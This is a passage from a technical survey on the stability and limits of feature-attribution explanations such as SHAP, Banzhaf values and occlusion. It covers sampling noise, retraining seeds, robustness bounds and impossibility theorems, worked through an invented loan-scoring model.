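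Hwang and colleagues suspect that rankings on this data set are so unstable because many features have small scores of similar size, so slight changes reorder them. They showed that average scores are small but didn't measure the gaps between the scores of neighbouring features in individual borrowers' rankings. For several models on this data set, rankings varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones, perhaps because the feature scores for confident predictions were smaller.

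Runs also disagreed on a data set with many more features, 278 for each of 84 heart patients. The top feature differed in 34 to 38 percent of run pairs. KernelSHAP gave only ten features nonzero scores in each run, and two runs typically shared about half of them. Most of the differences in the top three involved a feature that the other run had scored zero. With 278 features, both the coalitions and the background rows contribute to the noise, and this experiment doesn't separate their effects.

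### How much disagreement counts as a lot

Hwang and colleagues compare their results with two null models, which are artificial sources of disagreement that serve as yardsticks. The yardstick for the size of the scores divides a fixed total, T, at random among n features, with a share ρ going on average to a leading group of r features. The expected squared distance between two such sets of scores is

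( 2T² / (κ + 1) ) · ( 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(n − r) )

where a larger κ means less randomness. The yardstick for rankings, called the Mallows model, starts from one shared ranking and shuffles it. The probability of each shuffled ranking is proportional to q^s, where s is the number of feature pairs that it puts in the opposite order and q is between 0.3 and 0.5.

Almost no pair of runs exceeded the first yardstick, but many exceeded the second. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, because an analyst who checks only the size of the changes would miss the changes in rank. They are right about the ranks, but neither yardstick is a very demanding test of this. With their settings, the first gives a threshold of about 0.125 for a data set with ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, random backgrounds moved the scores by an average of only 0.006 to 0.010 from those computed with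 the full training data, so the changes were unlikely to reach that threshold.

The ranking threshold, by contrast, is too strict. For the top three features, it is the null model's average Jaccard distance at its mildest setting (q = 0.3), which is 0.298 for German Credit. The smallest possible distance above zero is 0.5, so any change in the top three exceeds the threshold. For FT-Transformer with random rows, the top three differed in 24 to 49 percent of run pairs, depending on the data set. That is less often than in the null model itself, where the Mallows formula implies that two rankings drawn at q = 0.3 have different top-three features about 57 percent of the time. Some other combinations of model and sampling method reached 65 percent.

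Hwang and colleagues describe the thresholds as reference points, not significance tests. The raw frequencies are easier to interpret because a reader can judge whether it is acceptable for the leading reason to change in 43 percent of repeats.

Agreement between runs also varies widely from one individual to another, which averages don't show. One applicant in German Credit had a 94 percent predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, but no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The applicant's number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case, and for the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. A single run doesn't show how stable an applicant's rankings are.

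### Steady scores from cluster centres

Reusing the same background rows, like fixing the random seed, makes repeated runs agree more closely without making the scores more accurate. For large data sets, the SHAP library's documentation suggests another option, which is to group similar rows by k-means clustering and use the centre of each group as a background row. Scores based on these cluster centres, mentioned earlier, repeat well but can differ sharply from scores based on the full training data.

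Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features computed with 100 centres to those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the two sets differed in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent for random rows and 16 percent for compressed rows. With centres, the other models had differences in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks gave slightly different outputs in the reference runs.

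A cluster centre describes a typical borrower, and a nonlinear model's output for a typical borrower generally differs from its average output over real borrowers. Rare values that strongly affect the prediction, such as a long series of missed payments, may not appear in the centres. An analyst who chose k-means to save time but wants to compare a borrower with the lender's actual customers would do better with random rows, even though they give a slightly different answer each time.

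Switching to the conditional value function doesn't remove the noise either. On Diabetes, Hwang and colleagues repeated a conditional estimate, which replaces removed features with values consistent with the remaining ones. The top three features were identical in 84 percent of run pairs, averaged over two neural networks, compared with 77 percent when the replacement values came from ordinary background rows. The two estimates also used different software and sample sizes, so the improvement may not be due to the conditional approach.

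### Models that answer at random

Language models add noise of their own, because they usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of 0 the model should always pick the most likely word. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which word ranks as most likely, and that one changed word affects all the words after it. Some systems don't offer the temperature setting, and GPT-5 was one of them, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

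An analyst with access to the model's word probabilities can avoid most of this by tracking the probability of one fixed answer, as the leave-one-out methods described earlier do. An analyst who has only the written answers first has to convert them into numbers. The experiments in *llmSHAP* convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and define v(S) as the similarity between the answer to the masked prompt and the answer to the full one.

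Random answers break completeness because the Shapley formula uses the same coalition more than once. In a prompt with two sentences, A and B, the output for A alone is added in A's score, as the result of adding A to a blank prompt, and subtracted in B's score, as the starting point for adding B. Its weight is one half both times, so the two terms cancel in the total if the output is the same. If one run gives 0.7 for A's score and another gives 0.5 for B's, the total is off by 0.1.

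*llmSHAP* compares four ways of handling this. The third in the table calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while leaving the others in place, and averages each feature's values over the groups that contain it.

| Method | Model calls for ten features | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new answer each time | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
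| Shapley formula, stored answers | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three features | About 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

Storing answers restores completeness and takes a tenth of the calls that the plain formula needs. But it makes the model look more predictable than it is. *llmSHAP* warns that this may mislead users, who see scores that add up for a model that could give a different answer next time.

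The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player are also weaker than they look, because the axioms hold only for the answers the model happened to give, not for its typical behaviour. A symptom that has no influence on a diagnosis is certain to score zero only if every answer with the symptom gives exactly the same value as the matching answer without it, and random answers rarely do. Storing the answers doesn't solve this, because those with and without the symptom are still separate random draws.

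An analyst can estimate typical behaviour by averaging the values of several answers to each masked prompt. Averaging ten answers reduces the noise in each value by a factor of about three but takes ten times as many calls. *llmSHAP* points out that averaging doesn't restore completeness if each use of a coalition gets a fresh average. Storing and reusing the averages would both reduce noise and restore completeness, although the number of calls would still double with every added feature.

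*llmSHAP* also includes a small test in which GPT-4.1 mini suggested a diagnosis from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. The benchmark was the plain Shapley formula with new answers each time. Scores from stored answers stayed closest to it as the number of symptoms changed, leave-one-out scores fluctuated the most, and the sliding window fell in between. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both full Shapley calculations and roughly linearly for the other two methods. Because the benchmark was itself random, even a perfect method would not have matched it exactly. Using stored answers amounts to repeating the benchmark calculation with new random answers, so its similarity to the benchmark is roughly the highest a faster method could achieve.

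## How explanations change with the input and with retraining

Exact scores for a deterministic model are the same on every run, but they can change if the input changes slightly or if someone retrains the model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, by Lin, Covert and Lee, derives limits on how much the scores can change in each case.

### How steep the model is

If a model has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. For a model with three numerical features and L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. Replacing the removed features with the same values in both the old and new inputs can't increase the distance between them, so every v(S) also changes by at most 0.2. Each feature's score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most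 0.4. The straight-line distance between the old and new lists of scores is therefore at most √3 × 0.4, or about 0.69.

For n features, the limit is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√n · L · ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the attribution for input x and the double bars mean straight-line distance. It holds for occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values when the fillings are constants or background data.

Conditional fillings change with the kept features, so the bound needs two more assumptions. The model's output must never exceed B in absolute value, and the distribution of fillings must change by at most M times the distance between inputs. The constant L then becomes L + 2BM. For two standardized, normally distributed features and B = 1, Lin and colleagues' formula gives a 2BM of about 1.2 at a correlation of 0.5, 3.1 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99.

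Decision trees, unlike most neural networks, don't have a finite Lipschitz constant. If a tree gives six points for an income above 30,000 dollars, two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar can have scores that differ by six points. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives an earlier version of the limit that requires the cap on steepness to hold only for most pairs of nearby inputs. A tree can meet that requirement, but the guarantee may then not cover an applicant near the threshold.

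The scoring rules also differ in how far their scores can move together, which the general limit doesn't show. Suppose no masked output changes by more than δ. If the full output rises by δ and every output with one feature missing falls by δ, every occlusion score rises by 2δ, which is the limit. Banzhaf values can't all move that far at once. Two of Lin and colleagues' results together imply that the whole list of Banzhaf values moves by at most 2δ in Euclidean distance, however many features there are. With 100 features, the list of occlusion scores can move ten times as far.

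Lin and colleagues tested the limit on a logistic regression with four features, where they could calculate L. With constant and background fillings, the largest changes in the Shapley values stayed below the limit and grew in proportion when the team scaled up the model's coefficients. With conditional fillings and two perfectly correlated features, the limit was infinite but the measured changes were finite, though larger than with the other fillings. The limits describe the worst case anywhere in the input space, so they give little information about how far a typical explanation will move.

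### Early tests on nearby inputs

Researchers measured this kind of sensitivity before they had limits for it. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) looked for the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the input, within a small neighbourhood of that input. On artificial two-feature data, LIME and SHAP explanations were steady for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a small neural network. According to Lin and colleagues, the study also covered occlusion.

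*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanation methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to provide correct scores to compare against. SHAP was the most robust by the Lipschitz measure. LIME appeared to be the least robust method overall but gave the most accurate explanations, so measuring robustness is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

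### What smoothing costs

The limits suggest that a smoother model should have steadier explanations. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to lower a network's Lipschitz constant. Lin and colleagues trained networks on wine-quality data and three image data sets, and found that heavier decay made the scores change less when they perturbed the inputs. Accuracy hardly changed on three of the four data sets, but heavy decay made a ResNet-50 less accurate on photographs.

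Some of the measured change in the Shapley values was probably sampling noise. The team estimated these values from 10,000 coalitions, and on small colour photographs they moved by about 0.1 at every perturbation size. Occlusion scores, which the team computed exactly, moved about 20 times as far when the perturbation was 20 times larger. The occlusion results are therefore better evidence that weight decay helps.

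An analyst who can't retrain the model can add noise to the input and average the results. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a variant of LIME called C-LIME, doubling the standard deviation of the noise halves the limit on how fast the explanation can change.

The drawback is that the explanation describes an average over a neighbourhood instead of the model's output on one input. The tree with the income threshold gives 6 points to an applicant who earns 31,000 dollars. Averaging the output over incomes drawn from a normal distribution around 31,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000, turns the six-point jump into a slope of at most 1.2 points per thousand dollars, but it also lowers the applicant's output to 4.1 points. Doubling the noise halves the maximum slope and lowers the averaged output to 3.6. Using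 100 noisy copies for each coalition also takes 100 times as many model calls.

### Two models with the same predictions

Lin and colleagues prove that when the model changes, the attribution changes by at most 2√n times the largest gap between the two models' outputs. This gap is measured over every possible input, including unrealistic ones, for constant or background fillings, but only over realistic inputs for conditional fillings.

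The earlier model outputs the first of two identical features and ignores the second. A retrained model could do the reverse and still agree with the original on all real data. For the input (1, 1), background fillings give Shapley values of (0.5, 0) for the original model and (0, 0.5) for the retrained one. Conditional fillings give (0.25, 0.25) for both.

Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with two logistic regressions that relied on different copies of a duplicated feature. The two models' Shapley values barely differed with conditional fillings but could differ greatly with the other fillings. The advantage of conditional fillings shrank as the researchers weakened the correlation between the copies, because the models then disagreed on more of the real data.

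### Retraining with another seed

Retraining usually changes some predictions too, so a fair comparison of explanations uses models of similar accuracy and inputs for which they make the same prediction. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, made this comparison using pools of 100 neural networks. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout), or all three. They measured how many top features two networks shared when both predicted the same class.

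On three tabular data sets, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The differences were smaller on two image data sets. Occlusion showed the same general pattern as the gradient-based methods, so noise from sampling coalitions can't explain it.

Hwang and colleagues found that whether the model's seed or the explainer's seed matters more depends on the data. The model mattered far more in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which compared 20 small neural networks trained on breast cancer data with 30 features. For 87 percent of feature pairs, more than a tenth of the networks disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. When the team explained a single network 20 times with new background rows, that figure was 11 percent.

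Correlated features are especially prone to these reversals, since a model can use either one with little loss of accuracy. Boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, can amplify a small initial difference in how much the model uses each feature. If the first tree splits on income, it removes much of the error that a correlated debt ratio could have explained, so splitting on the debt ratio is less useful in later trees. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two features' scores, where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratios of how often trees used each feature were only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

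Even a modest imbalance can change the reason a person receives. In a loan simulation by Caraker and colleagues that used five correlated income features, the top reasons from 25 retrained models conflicted for 43 percent of the applicants who were denied.

### Is a stable ranking impossible?

Caraker and colleagues argue that no ranking of correlated features can have all the properties people want. Their argument concerns rankings by average importance over a data set, and it has four premises:

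- **Faithfulness:** if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stability:** the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- **Strictness:** the ranking has no ties. (The paper calls this "complete", but it has nothing to do with scores adding up.)
- **Reversal:** for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores j higher and another that scores k higher.

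The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the ranking puts j above k. Stability means it does so for every model, including one that scores k higher than j. But faithfulness requires the ranking to put k above j for that model.

The proof is valid, but it doesn't need strictness. Faithfulness to one model requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to the other requires ranking k above j, so no single ranking can satisfy both, even if ties are allowed. The paper's slogan "pick two" is misleading because faithfulness and stability conflict even without strictness.

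Ties help only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, which forbids the ranking from contradicting a model's order but lets it leave features tied. Caraker and colleagues use this definition when they say that ties have zero "unfaithfulness". The result is then more modest and applies only to strict rankings. If equally good models disagree about the order of two features, any fixed strict ranking contradicts some of them. This gives little reason to give up on stable explanations.

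Correlation between two features is also not enough to satisfy the reversal premise. If the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure, each order is equally likely, and two retrained models rank them in opposite orders half the time. But one of two correlated features can be much more important than the other. In Caraker and colleagues' Lending Club data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order was stable because age was about three times as important.

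Their survey of 77 public data sets found at least one unstable correlated pair in 68 percent of them. This shows the problem is common, but a data set counts as unstable even if only one of its pairs is. It also isn't clear how different two features must be to avoid this instability. At a correlation of 0.9, with true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the reversal rate was 48 percent in one of their experiments and zero in another.

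Conditional fillings can also weaken the reversal premise. In the example with identical features, every model with the same predictions gives the two features equal conditional scores, so no reversal occurs. When the features are imperfectly correlated, small differences can still reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues report that switching methods didn't help, but they acknowledge that the SHAP library setting they tested doesn't compute conditional values exactly.

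### Ties and averages over models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, averages the absolute SHAP values of independently trained models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), a companion paper, reports that changing only the seed makes the models independent enough to remove most of the boosting bias when the relationship is linear. In one set of simulations, averaging 25 models cut the reversal rate within correlated groups from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

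Averaging can't settle the order of two equally important features, though. Two averages of 25 models will rank them in opposite orders half the time, just as two single models do. Handling ties requires a separate rule, such as declaring a tie whenever the gap between the average scores is less than about two standard errors.

Separating close scores can also take many models. For the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data, averaging 25 boosted-tree models lowered the reversal rate only from 45 to 30 percent. Caraker and colleagues report zero reversals with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they were probably comparing a single average with itself. Their formula suggests that lowering the rate to 5 percent would take about 120 models.

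An average also may not describe any individual model. In the example with identical features, averaging (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) gives (0.25, 0.25), although each model uses only one of the features. That average may suit the biologist from the earlier comparison of value functions, but someone denied a loan by a particular model needs that model's scores, perhaps with a warning that the reason could change if the model were retrained.

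### Language models with different seeds

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model for each of several classification tasks. They kept copies with similar accuracy and compared explanations of texts that all of them classified the same way. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the words, without removing anything. This method is deterministic, so the differences between the copies' explanations came from training.

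How much the copies' explanations disagreed depended on the task. When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other "James", each copy's explanation correlated almost perfectly with the average of the others. When only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Removal-based scores would probably be unreliable for that class too. Deleting any word leaves a sentence that still lacks "John", so every score would be near zero and their order mostly arbitrary.

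All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, except for a small classification layer that started with random ones. Training whole models from scratch might produce more disagreement, since starting weights mattered most in Apicella and colleagues' tests on tabular data.

Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews and ranked words by the attention they received inside the network. About 14.5 percent of neighbouring word pairs had an unstable order. Training for three passes through the data instead of one did not change this share.

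## Why a simple explanation cannot be exact on every masked input

More model calls reduce sampling noise, and averaging over retrained models reduces the effect of the training seed. Neither corrects an explanation of the full input that gives wrong predictions for versions with parts removed. In the invented loan model, the exact Shapley values are 5 for each income figure (A and B) and 2 for the declaration (C). They predict 10 points for an unsigned form, but the model gives it 6. Calculating these values already used the model's output on all eight versions of the form, so more model calls would not remove the error.

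Zhang and colleagues prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable whenever the explanation has to be simpler than the model. They call this the "impossible trinity" because no method can be interpretable, efficient (that is, exact) and consistent at the same time.

### The premises and the proof

The theorem holds for any set G of functions that people can read, as long as the model v being explained is not in G. For most attribution methods, G contains linear functions like those that LIME fits.

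Removal consistency then requires the method to return the same function g from G for every masked version of the input, and exactness requires g(S) to equal v(S) for every coalition S. This exactness is a much stronger requirement than completeness on the original input. Keeping (5, 5, 2) for all eight forms satisfies both removal consistency and completeness on the full form, so the conflict appears only when the explanation must also be exact for each masked version.

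Suppose a method meets all these demands. Then g and v agree on every coalition, so they are the same function. But g is in G and v is not, which is a contradiction.

The loan model is not linear. The blank form scores 0, and A or B alone scores 6. A linear function that matched these scores would add 6 points for each, so it would predict 12 for the two together, but the model gives 6.

The analyst has to compromise. One option is to report the whole table of outputs, which is exact and consistent but usually too long to read. The others are to recalculate the scores for each masked version of the input, or to keep (5, 5, 2) and accept its errors. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) also accepts errors but distributes them differently. Its method adjusts an image's attribution so that the scores in each of many regions add up to roughly that region's actual effect on the output, without requiring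 an exact total for the whole image.

Neither the number of model calls nor the running time appears anywhere in the proof, so better sampling can't remove the limit.

### Whether the theorem only restates its premise

The theorem assumes that the model isn't readable, and it follows directly that no readable function equals the model. The difficulty is in choosing G, the set of functions that count as readable. Zhang and colleagues argue in their appendix that an infinitely large language model with perfect knowledge and truthfulness would be interpretable, efficient and consistent, because it could serve as its own explanation. This is consistent with the theorem only because they assume the model belongs to G.

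The theorem still rules out some fixes that people might naturally try when SHAP explanations become inconsistent after a word is deleted. Fixing a bug, drawing a larger sample or choosing better axioms cannot help while the explanation is a list of fixed scores and the model is nonlinear.

Widening G doesn't remove the problem either, unless G grows to include the model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the same proof by contradiction with a much broader definition of readable. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that calculates it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and an explanation may be any function with a sufficiently short program. If the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's, the explanation and the model must differ on some input, because otherwise the explanation's program would also calculate the model. The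 proof applies to decision trees, lists of rules and every other format. Under this definition, a simple explanation can still be exact for some nonlinear models, because their programs are very short. The loan model is one, since a single sentence describes it exactly.

The theorem alone does not indicate how large the error is. It guarantees only that at least one prediction among the 2^n masked inputs is wrong. For a 20-word sentence, that could mean an error of 0.001 on one of about a million masked versions, which is too small to matter.

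Rao's counting argument shows that if a model's yes-or-no answers follow no pattern, any program up to about 18 percent as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any program even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong, because a program that stores 60 percent of the table and answers "no" everywhere else is wrong on only about 20 percent of the inputs. With 20 features, 18 percent of the table is about 189,000 bits, while a list of 20 scores needs only 640 bits at ordinary precision. So almost certainly no list of scores could get more than three-quarters of such a model's answers right. Trained models do have patterns, and how accurate a short explanation can be depends on the particular model.

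### Measuring the error

Zhang and colleagues measure the size of the failure by the interpretation error. In its most common form, this is the root-mean-square gap between the explanation and the model over all the masked inputs:

I(v, g) = √( (1/2^n) · Σ_S ( v(S) − g(S) )² )

They also use the average absolute gap, and the share of masked inputs on which the gap exceeds some tolerance. The choice matters, as four linear explanations of the loan model show:

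| Scores for A, B, C | Starting value | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error | Largest error | Forms predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 (Shapley) | 0 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 4 | 6 of 8 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 (least-squares fit) | 0 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 of 8 |
| 6, 6, 6 (occlusion) | −6 | 3.67 | 2.25 | 6 | 3 of 8 |

Every linear explanation has a root-mean-square error of at least 1.5 and a largest error of at least 2. The Banzhaf values have the smallest root-mean-square error. Occlusion has by far the largest errors but is exact on the most masked inputs.

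The table also shows that a wrong estimate of the Shapley values can describe the model better than the exact values do. For example, a KernelSHAP run might return (4.5, 4.5, 1.5), which are not the Shapley values but predict the model's outputs more accurately.

A low interpretation error doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because the error is averaged over all coalitions and gives the original input no special weight. Take a model that multiplies 20 features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. It outputs 1 for the full input and 0 for every other coalition. An explanation with a starting value of zero and a score of zero for every feature is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 coalitions, but that coalition is the full input, the one being explained. The Shapley values, 1/20 each, are exact on the full input but off by 0.5 on average across all coalitions.

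*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds the same contrast between tests that insert features and tests that delete them. In an insertion test, the explanation starts from the blank input and adds the scores of the inserted features. For a product of features, setting every score to zero gives a total error of at most 1 over all subsets. In a deletion test, the explanation starts from the full output and subtracts the scores of the deleted features. *Sum-of-Parts* derives the smallest total error any attribution can achieve in this test and conjectures that it grows exponentially with the number of features.

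These totals can grow even when the average gap per subset falls, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. For the product of features, the smallest possible total absolute gap in the deletion test rises from 251 with 10 features to 184,755 with 20, while the average per subset falls from 0.25 to 0.18. For a sum of two products, *Sum-of-Parts* fits a curve to the smallest total insertion error. The curve grows by about 22 percent with each added feature, while the number of subsets doubles. At 20 features, it gives a total of about 204, or 0.0002 per subset. These results rule out an attribution that passes every test, but they don't show that the typical prediction gets worse for larger inputs.

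### Which masked inputs count

The interpretation error also depends on which masked inputs the analyst includes. The formula "6 for A and 6 for B" is exact on the four loan forms with a signed declaration, so its average error is zero if the analyst leaves out the unsigned forms. Rao's claim that an explanation simpler than the model must have a positive average error holds only if the average covers every input on which the two might differ.

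The formula's errors reappear when someone removes the declaration. For an unsigned form with both income figures, the formula predicts 12 and the model gives 6. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a general version of this problem, which it calls a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any readable function can achieve. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. The proof finds the input where the explanation has its largest error and builds a neighbourhood that includes it. For the loan model and linear explanations, d is 2, the largest error of the scores (4, 4, 2).

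The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood may be far from anything the user will ask about. For example, an applicant whose declaration is already on file has no reason to worry about predictions for unsigned forms.

### How often an explanation must be wrong

Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the share of masked inputs that an explanation gets wrong. They break each function into the same kind of +1 and −1 terms that OddSHAP uses, with one term for each group of features. If the model and the explanation differ in k of these terms, the explanation is wrong on at least 1/k of masked inputs.

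If the explanation and the model differ in a single term, they disagree on every masked input, because that term is never zero. The least-squares fit to the loan model differs from it in four terms, so it must be wrong on at least two of the eight forms, and it is wrong on five. The bound is weak for a model with many interactions. If all 2^n terms differ, it guarantees only one wrong prediction, as the original theorem did.

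Zhang and colleagues present this as an uncertainty principle that links error to inconsistency, but both factors in it compare the explanation with the model. It therefore does not show whether several explanations agree with each other. To measure that agreement, they define the distance between two explanations as the square root of the summed squared differences between their coefficients on these terms. By Parseval's identity, this distance equals the root-mean-square difference between their predictions over all coalitions. The Shapley values and the least-squares fit to the loan model are 0.87 apart.

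### Using more than one explanation

An analyst can lower the error by dividing the masked inputs into groups and explaining each group separately. Zhang and colleagues' main quantitative theorem puts a price on this. Suppose group i uses the readable function g_i, and let ḡ be the average of all the g_i. For any two functions, define the distance within a group as

d_i(g, h) = √( (1/2^n) · Σ_{S in group i} ( g(S) − h(S) )² )

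The total error adds up d_i(v, g_i) over the groups, and the total inconsistency adds up d_i(g_i, ḡ). The theorem states that

total error + total inconsistency ≥ I(v, g*)

where g* is the best single readable explanation of all the masked inputs.

The loan model's inputs divide naturally by whether the declaration is present. For the unsigned forms, the least-squares fit starts at 1.5, gives 3 points each to A and B, and misses each of the four outputs by 1.5. For the signed forms, giving 6 points to each is exact. Together, the two fits have an error of 1.06, compared with 1.5 for the best single fit. Their average starts at 0.75 and gives 4.5 points each to A and B. Within its own group, each fit differs from that average by 0.92, so the total inconsistency is 1.84. The error and inconsistency add up to 2.90, well above the bound of 1.5.

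Explaining each of the eight versions of the form with its own Shapley values reduces the error to zero but raises the total inconsistency to 7.60.

### Repairing the proof

The published proof contains several mistakes, but the bound still holds for linear explanations. The proof begins by treating the distance between g_i and ḡ within a group as equal to their distance over all the masked inputs. For the fit to the unsigned forms, the two distances are 0.92 and 1.30. The rest of the proof doesn't use this equality.

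The triangle inequality implies that the distance from v to g_i plus the distance from g_i to ḡ is at least the distance from v to ḡ. Adding this up over the groups shows that the total error plus the total inconsistency is at least the sum of the distances d_i(v, ḡ), which is 2.32 in the two-group example.

The theorem then claims that this sum is at least the corresponding sum for g*, and that the sum for g* equals I(v, g*). The equality is false. The best single fit has an error of 1.5 over all the forms, but its errors on the signed and unsigned forms, measured separately, add up to 2.05. The equals sign should be "at least", because a sum of group distances is never smaller than the overall distance. The first claim can also fail, because g* minimises the overall error, not the sum over groups.

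A shorter argument avoids both problems. The sum of the distances d_i(v, ḡ) is at least the overall error of ḡ (1.68 in the example). If ḡ is readable, its error is at least that of the best readable explanation (1.5), so the sum has the same lower bound.

That route needs the average explanation to be readable, which isn't automatic. An average of linear functions is linear, but an average of short explanations may be long. Suppose readable explanations may mention only one feature, and a model gives one point for A and one for B. Four such explanations are each exact on one version of the input:

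| Features left in place | Model's output | Explanation for this version |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 points for A |
| A | 1 | Always 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 point for B |
| A, B | 2 | Start at −1, 3 points for B |

The four explanations average to one point for A and one for B, which is the model itself. The total error is zero, and so is the total inconsistency, because each explanation agrees with the average on the one version where it applies. But the best single explanation with one feature has an error of 0.5, so the bound fails. LIME's penalty for long lists is meant to produce short explanations like these, so an analyst who uses it can't rely on the theorem without checking the average. The example also shows a weakness in the inconsistency measure, which is zero here even though few readers would call these four explanations consistent.

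### When lower error forces less agreement

When the sum of error and inconsistency is above Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, one can fall while the other stays the same, or both can fall together. The bound therefore doesn't by itself establish the trade-off they describe, in which reducing the error typically requires more inconsistency.

For example, neither loan fit gives C a score, because C never varies within either group. The analyst could give C 1.5 points in both fits and lower the starting value for the signed forms by 1.5 to compensate. Every prediction in use would stay the same, so the error would still be 1.06, but the total inconsistency would drop from 1.84 to 1.50. The average of the two fits would then be exactly the best single explanation, (4.5, 4.5, 1.5).

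A real trade-off does exist under narrower conditions. If the explanations are linear and each is the least-squares fit for its group, Pythagoras' theorem gives

(error of the fits)² + (their distance from g*)² = (error of g*)²

where all three are root-mean-square values over all the masked inputs, and each masked input uses its own group's fit. Within each group, the errors left over by a least-squares fit are at right angles to every linear function, including the difference between that fit and g*. This is why the squares add up.

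| Explanations of the loan model | Error | Distance from the best single explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One fit for all forms | 1.50 | 0 |
| Two fits, divided by whether C is present | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Eight exact explanations | 0 | 1.50 |

Here any reduction in error moves the predictions away from those of the best single explanation, by an amount the analyst can calculate in advance. More model calls would help estimate these figures for a larger input, but wouldn't change them. The error of g* depends only on the model, the masked inputs included and the functions that count as readable. To lower it without changing the model or the set of masked inputs, the analyst has to allow explanations more complicated than a list of scores.

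## Adding interactions to the explanation

In the loan model, a signed declaration adds six points to a form with both income figures and nothing to any other form. A single score for the declaration can't represent this, but an explanation can also score combinations of features, called interactions. Including interactions widens the set of functions that count as readable, so the explanation can fit the model more closely, but the reader has more numbers to interpret.

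### Writing the model as a sum of terms

Code each feature as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is missing. Any value function of n features then equals a sum of 2^n terms, called its Fourier expansion:

v(x) = Σ_T c_T · Π_{i in T} x_i

The sum runs over every group of features T, including the empty group. Each term multiplies the codes of the features in T by a coefficient c_T, which is the average of the output times that product over all coalitions. (OddSHAP uses the same terms, apart from their signs.) The loan model has eight coefficients:

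| Group | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 5.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For the unsigned form with both income figures, the codes are +1, +1 and −1. The first three terms add up to 9.75, and each of the other five subtracts 0.75, which leaves the correct output of 6.

If an explanation drops some terms and keeps the others unchanged, its squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients. The best linear fit drops the last four terms, so its root-mean-square error is √(4 × 0.75²) = 1.5. Adding the three pairwise terms cuts the error to 0.75, and adding the three-way term reduces it to zero.

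The pairwise explanation is still off by exactly 0.75 on all eight forms, and it predicts 11.25 points for the complete form. The linear fit has twice the error but is exact on three forms.

The earlier scores also follow from these coefficients. A feature's Banzhaf value is twice its own coefficient. Its Shapley value is twice the sum of c_T/|T| over the odd-sized groups T that contain it. C's Shapley value is therefore 2 × (0.75 + 0.75/3) = 2.

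### Scores for pairs of features

Coding missing features as 0 instead of −1 changes the coefficients but not the function. The loan model becomes 6A + 6B − 6AB + 6ABC, which has four terms instead of eight. Each income figure adds six points, having both subtracts six, and a complete form adds six more.

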